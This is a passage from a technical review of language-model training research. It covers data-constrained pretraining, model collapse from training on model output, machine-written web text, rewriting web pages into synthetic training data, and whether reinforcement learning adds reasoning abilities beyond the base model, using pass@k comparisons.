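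Another method is to hide random words during part of the training, so that a model can't rely on having memorised the exact passage. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added this to strong weight decay and estimated that it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. Their most striking result on a practical test, a 10-point rise in accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy started at 45 percent, which is worse than random guessing. Their more useful finding may be that the benefit of extra text grows with the size of the model. In the original Chinchilla formula the two are independent, so it probably understates what large models lose when text is scarce.

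If the gains in Kim and colleagues' comparison held at full scale, they would postpone the shortage of text by between ten months and two and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion effective tokens already allows for repetition, but the ordinary method in that comparison also repeated its text, so the gains would come on top of that allowance. Factors of 2.09 and 3.75 would make the stock worth about 630 or 1,100 trillion tokens, and training sets have grown by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 a year, depending on the period. However, the largest text in those pretraining comparisons had 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/28,000 the size of the largest disclosed training set, and nobody has published a test of these methods near that scale.

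## Whether machine-written text helps or harms pretraining

Kim and colleagues improved a small model by adding text written by other models to its training data. Other well-known research has found that models get worse when they train on model output. The two results are fairly consistent, because the training data differed. In the experiments where models got worse, each model trained mostly or only on the previous model's output, and the human text disappeared. Model-written text that helps is usually based on a human document, and developers mix it with human text.

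### How model collapse works

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied chains of models in which each is trained on the previous model's output. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety along such a chain.

A bell curve is the simplest example. Draw 100 values from it and fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those values most probable. Then draw 100 values from the new curve and repeat. The new curve is centred on the average of the sample, and the values always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true centre, so the fitted curve comes out slightly too narrow. With M values per generation, the expected variance (a measure of spread) after n generations is:

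$$\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^{n}\times\text{the original variance}$$

With 100 values, the variance falls by 1 percent a generation, which leaves about 37 percent after 100 generations.

A standard statistical correction removes this bias, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero. With the correction, the average variance over many chains stays constant, but only because a few chains become very wide. A typical chain still narrows by about 1 percent a generation.

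When language models train on text written by earlier models, rare subjects tend to disappear first. If one document in 1,000 mentions some disease, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37 percent chance of containing no mention of it. A model that learns only from a sample with no mention, and reproduces it faithfully, will never mention the disease, and neither will later models trained only on its output. Real models add two more kinds of error, because a network can't represent every pattern exactly and training doesn't find the best possible fit.

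In a test on language, the team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. Each later model trained on text generated by the one before it. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered perplexity (lower is better) from 115 to 34, and training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. By the fifth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with text about translation into more than 100 languages. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, the models got only slightly worse.

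This setup was harsher than normal practice. The team did not filter the output and generated it with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unusual ones.

### What keeping the original text changes

Old web pages remain when new ones appear, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They trained chains of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The loss rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell at every model size when the new stories were added to the old ones. In a third version, the synthetic data grew just as fast but the originals were left out. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger amount of data doesn't explain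 the difference.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so it shows the value of keeping a good original source, whether or not a human wrote it.

For a simpler kind of model, linear regression, Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the error exactly. Each generation fits a linear formula to noisy data from the formulas before it. If the first model has error e, the nth has:

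$$\text{replacing: } n\,e \qquad\qquad \text{adding: } e\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^{2}}\right)\le\frac{\pi^{2}}{6}\,e\approx 1.64\,e$$

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original if each generation's data replaces the previous data, but only 1.63 times if it is added to the previous data. The nth generation's data makes up 1/n of the collection when it is added, and because the error is squared, its contribution to the error shrinks to 1/n².

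Still, limiting the damage doesn't improve the models. In this calculation, the hundredth model has a hundred times as much data as the first but is 63 percent less accurate. The result also varies by type of model. Image generators trained on growing collections of faces kept the main differences between people but lost details such as glasses.

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) found in *Lost in Retraining* that, for some simple statistical models, a single outside data point in each generation prevents collapse, however many self-generated points accompany it. But the resulting models can still be inaccurate. By their formula, a model that gets m outside points per generation is roughly as accurate as an estimate from 2m real observations, so a model that gets one point per generation is about as accurate as if it had seen only two real observations.

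Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that under some standard statistical assumptions, models can stay accurate while the human share of a growing training set falls towards zero. They also constructed cases outside those assumptions in which models collapse arbitrarily fast, even with the original data still in the training set. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a threshold for the ratio of human to synthetic data, above which a chain of models settles within a fixed distance of a stable state. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) similarly reports that training image models is more stable if the first model is already close to the human data and every round keeps a meaningful share of real images.

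A model can perform well on average while losing rare cases. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) studies models that each train on fixed quotas of fresh real data and the previous model's output. It uses measurements from one generation to estimate the chance that later models will stop covering a rare group adequately. Changes to training can slow the loss. In *ForTIFAI* (2025), mixtures of bell curves kept their shape for more generations when each refit left out the samples to which the current model assigned the highest probability.

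These theorems concern models far simpler than a large language model, so their exact thresholds probably don't carry over. But both the theorems and the experiments indicate that the danger comes from losing access to an outside source.

### How much of the web is machine-written

The web is the main place where developers might collect machine-written text by accident. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured the amount of it online for the Pew Research Center. They ran a detection program on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, taking 10,000 from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026.

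In the July 2026 crawl, a detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10 percent of pages. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35 percent. In 2026 the detector flagged about 9 percent of pages on commercial (.com) addresses, compared with 5 percent on .org and 1 percent on .edu and .gov.

The 35 percent figure is less certain. According to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10 to 15 percent of pages in a crawl carry a date its program could read, and those pages aren't a random sample. The detector also flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, so it produces some false positives. But Dolezal and colleagues also estimated 35 percent for newly published websites, using a different method and pages from the Internet Archive.

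Even given these figures, the web looks much more like the growing collection in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment than the chain that collapsed. Old pages remain, and people still seem to have written about two-thirds of the new pages with dates. People also filter machine-written text by choosing which pages to publish and often correcting them. Accidental collapse from training on web text therefore seems unlikely in the near future.

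Machine-written text already causes a smaller problem. Researchers who want to be sure their text is human-written now use old crawls, which don't cover recent events or new software. For recent subjects, developers have to rely on detectors or accept some machine-written pages.

### From synthetic textbooks to rewritten web pages

Microsoft's phi models made it popular in 2023 to generate training text deliberately. In this form of distillation, a stronger model wrote textbook-style lessons and exercises, and small models trained on them scored well for their size. But a model that writes millions of lessons from scratch tends to repeat the same topics and phrases.

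Rewriting partly avoids this by giving the model a different human-written document each time, so most of the variety comes from the web. The developer might ask the model to turn a page about bridges into a list of questions and answers, then do the same with a page about tax law.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared many ways of doing this. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests. In the rewriting runs, half the text was human, from the FineWeb pages rated highest for educational quality, and half was rewrites by Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The table includes the DataComp-LM selection, which was the best human dataset they tried, and Cosmopedia, an open collection of synthetic textbooks and stories.

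| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | 10.3 |
| Best-rated FineWeb pages | 11.8 |
| DataComp-LM selection | 13.8 |
| Half FineWeb, half rewrites in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half FineWeb, half tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half FineWeb, half questions and answers (FAQs) | 14.5 |
| Half FineWeb, half tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Half FineWeb, half mathematics problems with solutions | 15.3 |

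Polishing the prose helped less than changing the document's structure. The size of the rewriter hardly mattered once it had a billion parameters. With the mathematics prompt, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma produced slightly worse training data than the 1-billion-parameter version. This roughly held when the models trained on the data had up to 6.2 billion parameters, which is evidence against the idea that rewriting works mainly by passing on a bigger model's knowledge.

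Variety seemed to matter more than completeness. When Niklaus and colleagues asked for mathematics problems, Qwen 3 always supplied both a problem and a solution, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2 gave complete solutions only 68 percent of the time, yet models trained on its rewrites performed better. The team attributes this to Qwen 3's uniformity, a small-scale version of the narrowing in model collapse. But SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting, and across all the outputs uniformity was only weakly linked to low scores.

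Human text was still necessary. Models trained only on tutorials scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 for the mixture, because they did worse on tests of everyday language and common sense. Models trained on good human pages and rewritten bad ones scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for good pages alone. Some of the text that filters now remove could therefore be rewritten and used for training.

The scores probably overstate the improvement in general ability. Rewriting pages as questions and answers makes them look more like test questions, and the largest gains came on reading tests with that format. In later runs with SmolLM2 as the rewriter, training on tables raised the score on one reading test by 19 points. But on HellaSwag, where the model must pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, the score fell below the one from training on ordinary web text. Niklaus and colleagues warn that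 matching a test's format is different from having better data.

The most practical result of the FinePhrase project may be how little computing time it needed. The project rewrote FineWeb pages into a dataset of 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of processor time. An earlier project took roughly 352,000 hours to produce 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model.

### How much rewriting is worth paying for

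Computation spent on rewriting is no longer available for training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, added this trade-off to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E(R)+F(R,D,T)$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as before. R is the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of different tokens of human text. In the original formula E was a constant, but here it depends on the mixture:

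$$E(R)=E_0-\lambda_n\log\big(1-(1-\rho_n)R\big)-\lambda_s\log\big(\rho_s+(1-\rho_s)R\big)$$

The team fitted E₀ and the Greek letters to experiments. The term with λₙ grows as the share of human text in the mixture falls, and the term with λₛ grows as the share of rewrites falls. Using only one kind of text usually does some harm, and the best mixture balances these two terms.

F is a penalty for repeating human text, adapted from Lovelace and colleagues:

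$$F=P\,(1-R)^{s}\left(\frac{(1-R)D}{T}-1\right)$$

Adding machine rewrites of human pages has no benefit if the model sees no human page more than once. Suppose a developer has 5 billion unique tokens of human text and wants to train on 30 billion. Without rewrites, the model sees each page six times. If half the training text is rewrites, it sees each page three times, plus several new versions.

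The computation for the whole project is:

$$C = 6ND + 4N_rRD$$

The first part is the compute for ordinary training. The second is the compute for a rewriter with Nᵣ parameters, which uses about two operations per parameter to read each source token and two more to write each new token. If the rewriter is as large as the model and half the training text is rewrites, the total is 6ND + 2ND, or one-third more than training alone. A rewriter one-tenth the size adds 3 percent.

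In their first experiment, Roberts and colleagues assumed plenty of human text and used FinePhrase rewrites from SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained models with eleven different shares of rewrites and measured how well each predicted Paloma, a collection of 16 kinds of text. The best share of rewrites rose from under 10 percent at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to a projected 32 percent at 10²². The researchers attribute the rise partly to the fact that a rewriter of fixed size needs relatively less compute as the trained model grows. The best share levels off at 32 percent on Paloma, while the formula puts the limit at 77 percent for exam-style questions.

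The team then tested the projection on models with 22 billion parameters, using 33 times as much computation as the largest run used to fit the formula. They tried 0, 32, 50 and 100 percent rewrites. The 32 percent mix did best, and its loss was within 1.1 percent of the projection. The results below are in bits per byte, which measures loss per byte of text instead of per token. Lower is better.

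| Text to predict | No rewrites | 32 percent rewrites | SmolLM2, the rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| General web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Reddit forums | 1.089 | 1.022 | 1.001 |
| Programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 kinds | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

The model trained with rewrites beat SmolLM2, which wrote them, on 10 of the 16 kinds of text, using a tenth of the training computation. A rewriter's ability therefore doesn't strictly limit the model that learns from it. But the new model was 13 times as large as SmolLM2, and the version trained without rewrites already beat SmolLM2 on 6 of the 16.

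About a third of the improvement in the average comes from programming languages. SmolLM2 had trained on much better collections of code and mathematics than anything in FineWeb-Edu, the source of the human text here, and its rewrites probably contained some of what it had learned from them. In separate tests of mathematics and code, replacing all the human text with rewrites lowered the loss from 1.33 to 0.80 on mathematics and from 1.04 to 0.53 on code. Gains that large look like distillation, and a developer could presumably get many of them by training directly on the better human collections. On Wikipedia, where SmolLM2 had less of an advantage, the improvement was about 1 percent.

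### When the rewriter is no stronger than the model

The second experiment is closer to the situation of a leading developer, which has no better model to learn from. Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of human text. For each final model, they first trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over that text. They then used the rewriter to produce new versions of the text, and trained the final model on a mixture of the human text and the new versions.

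The models had 550 million to 3 billion parameters, with training budgets equal to 3 to 24 passes over the human text. Models trained on human text alone got worse after about three passes. At every size, the best mixture beat human text alone, even when the human-only run could stop at its best point. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites among those tested rose from 13 percent at the smallest budget to 71 percent at the largest. On exam-style questions, however, human text alone gave better results up to six passes.

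This is good evidence for self-generated data, although a stronger model contributed slightly. A model fresh from pretraining doesn't follow instructions, so the team trained each rewriter on 1,000 documents rewritten by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. Those documents total 7 million tokens, about 0.1 percent as much text as the 5 billion. That is probably too little to pass on many facts, but it may be enough to pass on a good way of explaining things. The cost formula also leaves out training the rewriter, which would add a third to the smallest budget and 4 percent to the largest.

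This loop doesn't collapse because the rewriter always works from a human page, so its output can't drift far unless it ignores the page. The original text also stays in the mixture, and the loop runs only once. Future rewriters will have trained on rewrites, and a careless developer could turn that into a longer chain. Mistakes should be less likely to build up if every generation goes back to the same human pages, but Roberts and colleagues didn't test several generations.

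Models that rewrite documents stray from the source fairly often unless they are trained not to. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong prompted a 1-billion-parameter model to turn documents into questions and answers. Only 35 percent of the results were faithful to the source, and 57 percent gave wrong or unsupported answers. After reinforcement learning with a reward for faithfulness, 96 percent were faithful.

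The trained rewriter helped models that had very little human text. For a model with 400 million parameters and 0.8 billion tokens of human text, repeating the text until it stopped helping worked as well as training on 6.6 billion fresh tokens. Adding rewrites raised that figure to 34 billion. When the rewriter was trained without the reward for faithfulness, the figure was about 14 billion. The rewriter was also rewarded for producing the text most useful to the model at its current stage, and without that reward the figure was 18 billion.

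Models with 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters scored slightly higher with rewrites than with the same amount of fresh human text. This can't be because a rewrite contains more about the world than a new page does. The usefulness reward relied on a collection of practice tasks, which probably pushed the rewriter towards exam-like text. The 2-billion-parameter model gained on a common-sense quiz but remained behind on HellaSwag. Yu and Xiong's rewriter also began as an outside model that had been trained on far more text than the 4 billion tokens available here, so some of its knowledge may have passed into the rewrites.

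It is unclear whether rewriting will keep helping as models grow. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used a similar rewriter on ordinary web pages, and the gain over human text alone fell from 14.5 percent for a 400-million-parameter model to 3.7 percent for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. In their later comparison of rewriting with repetition, the gain stayed between 7 and 8 percent from 400 million to 2 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues project that paraphrasing stops helping above 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues respond that their 22-billion-parameter model still benefited, but much of that benefit may have come from distillation, and their rewrites changed each page's structure as well as its wording. Their largest run was also about 50,000 times smaller than the largest current pretraining runs.

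### What a rewrite can and cannot add

Suppose a web page about a local railway mentions, between two adverts, that the line opened in 1887, eleven years before the harbour. A language model rewriting the page can remove the adverts and put the date in the first sentence. It can turn the page into questions, so that a model trained on them learns to retrieve the date as well as read it. It can also add that the harbour opened in 1898, which the page implies but doesn't state.

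These changes to form, emphasis and the links between facts add no information in the strict sense, but a model trained on a fact in several forms is more likely to be able to use it. This may be why new versions of a page keep helping after repeating the original has stopped helping. Zitong Yang and colleagues took the idea of links further by training a model on an existing text collection to write new documents related to the old ones. Roberts and colleagues note that these documents improved a 3-billion-parameter model without an outside rewriter.

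If a page doesn't name the railway's engineer but the rewrite does, the name either came from the rewriter's training data or was fabricated. A name from the training data is useful, but adding it is distillation when the rewriter is an outside model trained on more text. A fabricated name puts a false statement into the training set in the same confident style as the true ones. Yu and Xiong counted how many of a page's main points survived rewriting. Their trained rewriter kept 95 percent of them and left out far fewer than two earlier methods, one of which used a model 70 times its size.

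Rewriting therefore helps most with a shortage of quantity. In Yu and Xiong's experiments, which used a tenth of the recommended text, its advantage over repetition was a factor of 3.4 to 5.2. If that advantage held at full scale, it would postpone the shortage of text by one and a half to three years at recent rates of growth. Rewriting can also improve quality by making muddled explanations clear. It does very little for coverage, because a model can rewrite a machine's manual a thousand times without describing the noise the machine makes just before it jams, unless somebody has written that down.

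## Whether reinforcement learning teaches abilities the base model lacked

Training a model on its own attempts can take it beyond what it learned from human text only if that training adds abilities that pretraining didn't. Many researchers suspect that RL mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If so, the human text used in pretraining still limits what the model can do. Since 2025, researchers on both sides have tested this by giving models hundreds of attempts at each problem, before and after RL.

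### How a model learns from its own attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning it had only been pretrained. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The team skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model could find.

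At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For code, it ran tests. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting, a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. The training program then compared each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here r is an answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it has an A of +3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect.

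After 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its reasoning, often after writing "wait". Nobody had given it examples of this to train on, but the DeepSeek team credit pretraining with making it possible. The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could write plausible solutions for RL to select from.

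If all the answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average, every A is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question, however close some attempts came. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, this happens to a group of G independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴳ:

| Chance of success per attempt | All 8 fail | All 16 fail | All 512 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
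| 10 percent | 43% | 19% | almost never |
| 2 percent | 85% | 72% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 percent | 99% | 98% | 60% |

A group of answers to the same question provides no training signal if all of them are wrong or all of them are right. When all are right, the model no longer needs to train on that question. But the hardest problems, which could extend the model's abilities, also provide little signal. RL can help with them only if the model occasionally succeeds, or if what it learns on other problems carries over.

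### Counting the problems a model can solve

To find out whether RL adds new abilities, researchers compare a model's pass@k before and after RL. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first half the time and the second 2 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 26 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, it will almost certainly solve both, so its pass@256 is 99.7 percent. If the model always solves the first problem and never the second after RL, its pass@1 rises to 50 percent, but its pass@256 falls to 50 percent.

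Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On six mathematics tests, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, with versions trained by RL. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics with images. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

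The team also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed. Small models can therefore learn to solve more problems, but in this case the new ability came from a stronger model.

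Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model already contains every line of reasoning that its RL version uses. Their data don't fully support this. When they compared six RL methods, three had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the same competition problems, and all six did on an easier test. They also found that the base model assigns fairly high probability to the RL model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems. That measure is an average over all the tokens in an answer, so it could easily be high even if the few tokens that decide the outcome were unlikely.

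### How training loses solutions

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for why reinforcement learning can make a model unable to solve problems it used to solve. If the base model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no right answer, so training rarely reinforces the solution. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same parameters and make the model's output less varied. The model may lose the rare solution before training has reinforced it enough to keep it.

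Zhou's measurements are harder to rely on. The figures for the base model and the first RL run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on two tests, although the two papers describe training runs of different lengths. The paper also reports 654 lost problems in one difficulty band but only 201 in all bands together. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) provides better evidence that coverage shrinks. After training with a standard RL method, the model could no longer solve 6.3 percent of the problems the base model could solve, and it newly solved 5.4 percent. Training therefore mostly changed which problems the model could solve, with a small net loss.

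In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), every RL-trained model also used fewer distinct approaches to mathematics problems than its base model. Training methods designed to preserve variety did no better, because they rewarded different wording more than different ideas.

Much of the loss may come from training for too long on too few problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on new problems levels off after the first few epochs, while pass@k at high k keeps falling. This fits well with the table above, where pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4 between steps 150 and 450. That run used only 2,000 problems, with 128 in each step, so the model trained on each one about 29 times. R1-Zero's training went through its questions 1.6 times. A fall in pass@256 after so much repetition is weak evidence about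 whether a shorter run, or one with more problems, would have taught the model something new.

### Reaching harder problems

The first replies to Yue and colleagues argued that the team's RL runs had been too limited. ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged RL, trained for thousands of steps, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics, credits it with showing that performance can keep improving over such long runs. But ProRL's performance levelled off at about 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem. In *BroRL* (2025), many of the same researchers continued training from that point with 512 attempts per problem. The average mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.85, compared with 62.02 when training continued with 16 attempts. Programming scores rose by 1.48 points with 512 attempts and by 0.74 with 16.

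Larger groups should help because, as the table of failed groups shows, they are more likely to include at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, a group of 512 attempts has a 40 percent chance of including one, compared with less than 2 percent for a group of 16. But the gains were small, and average scores can't show whether the model solved any problems that the base model couldn't.

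Unfamiliar tasks provide clearer evidence of new ability. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested models on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, and which are probably much rarer in pretraining data than mathematics and code. RL raised pass@k on these puzzles even at large k, for both 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly links the disagreement between studies to how familiar the base model already is with the task. RL seems to sharpen familiar skills and sometimes to extend unfamiliar ones, plausibly because pretraining leaves less to learn about familiar tasks.

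In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a curriculum to address the failed groups directly. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, the model first attempted every training problem 256 times, to identify the problems at the edge of its ability. A teacher model then wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these. The team fine-tuned the model on the solutions and continued with RL on problems of suitable difficulty.

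Across three mathematics tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Summed over the five models, the number of test problems unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538.

The base models would probably have solved some of those 226 problems in a second set of attempts, without any training. A problem with a 1.2 percent success rate has a 5 percent chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and a 95 percent chance of being solved in another 256. Chance can also produce apparent losses, and 38 problems that the base models had solved were unsolved after training. The net fall of 188 in unsolved problems is therefore the safer figure, and it is still large.

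The cause of the improvement is less clear. The models trained with ordinary RL had no teacher, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the curriculum from that of the teacher's solutions. Each model received only 60 to 103 of these solutions, but they were for the problems where a hint would help most. One starting model, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt. That score is strangely low for such a model, and perhaps its answers hit the length limit before they reached a conclusion. If so, part of its later gain may come from finishing within the limit. The study gives good reason to think that a little help can let RL make progress on a problem the model always fails, but it doesn't show whether a model could provide that help for itself, for example by writing easier problems that lead up to the hard one.

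### Building new skills from simpler ones

RL might also teach a model to solve a hard problem it never practised. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four invented systems of calculation that a model could not have memorised from the web. In one, each value is a sequence of three letters, and adding two values means adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. For example, "A, C, Z" plus "B, B, C" gives "B, D, B".

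The team trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 single calculations, then tested them on 800 problems that each chain together two to five calculations. Among the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6 percent at least one time in eight. Its average success rate on these newly solved problems was about 60 percent.

The explanation is simple arithmetic. If a model gets each step right 30 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes five steps with probability

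$$0.3^5\approx 0.0024$$

At 70 percent per step, the probability of solving all five steps is about 17 percent. RL had improved the individual steps, which made the model better at chaining them. A sceptic can fairly answer that the base model could already solve the five-step problem, since with a 0.24 percent chance per attempt, 1,000 attempts would include at least one success about nine times in ten.

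This answer gets weaker as tasks get longer. If a model has a 50 percent chance of success at each step, its chance of getting through 50 steps is less than one in a quadrillion, and no feasible amount of sampling will find a success. At 99 percent per step, the chance is 61 percent. Long jobs for software agents consist of many dependent steps, so making each step more reliable could give a model abilities that its base version lacked for all practical purposes. But real jobs are messier than the invented calculations, and some steps may need knowledge that practice on the others can't provide.

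The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single calculations they had previously done well. RL maximises the average reward, so it can weaken one skill if that allows larger gains elsewhere.

### A few different choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the tokens responsible for the gain from RL. RL had raised a 4-billion-parameter base model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They had the base model write each answer, but inserted the RL model's top-ranked next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced about 4 percent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain.

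| How the answers were produced | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using its own top choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model with the RL model's choices wherever they differ | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

On the sceptical reading, the base model could already write 96 percent of a good answer, and opening with "Alright", as the RL model does, was alone enough to produce a third of the improvement. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this reading with evidence that RL changed the probabilities of the final output but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

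But even a few changes can matter, because each inserted token affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Adding "Wait" by rule hurt performance, so the RL model had apparently learned when a pause was useful. The base model's own preferences could not replace that knowledge.

With 256 attempts, the base and RL models each solved about 61 percent of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture solved 67.5 percent. Its lead over the RL model is probably real, with a 95 percent interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that an RL model's pass@k can understate what it has learned, because its choices are more useful when the output stays varied. Zhang and colleagues note that this does not prove RL created solutions the base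 model could never have found.

### What a high pass@k means

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. For a given problem, 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right answer, so a high score at large k may come entirely from guessing. Guessing also favours the base model, because its answers vary more. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, and the RL model gave 8.0.

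Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind rare successes by hand. On a set of school mathematics problems, they found valid reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 problems they examined that the base model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On the AIME, they found it for five problems out of six. The AIME sample is tiny, but base models also caught up on programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests and guessing hardly ever works. Lucky guesses probably inflate the base models' scores on some tests, but not enough to explain the whole pattern.

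Token limits cause the opposite error. A base model may know how to solve a problem but reach its limit before answering, so RL that teaches it to finish appears to teach new knowledge. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got them all wrong. Eight failures are weak proof of inability, since a model with a 10 percent success rate will fail eight times in a row 43 percent of the time. Even by this generous standard, RL rarely added new knowledge. Most of the gain came from finishing within the token limit and answering correctly more consistently.

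The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed, also matters. With enough attempts, even a program that picks tokens at random would write out any solution, so it would be true of every problem that the base model could already solve it. For this reason, Yue and colleagues limited k to between 128 and 1,024. If a model finds a solution once in a million attempts, and each attempt takes 5,000 tokens, the search takes 5 billion tokens for one problem. Without a verifier, nobody could pick the right answer out of the million. Training would almost never find it either, because only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 attempts would contain it. A model that RL has taught to solve such a problem half the time has gained an ability in any useful sense of the word.

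Rare solutions are more useful when answers are easy to check. A mathematician with a proof checker can run 1,000 attempts and keep the one that works, so a fall in pass@1,000 means fewer problems solved. A model that has lost its rare solutions also has less to learn from in the next round of self-improvement.

### From small models to the largest

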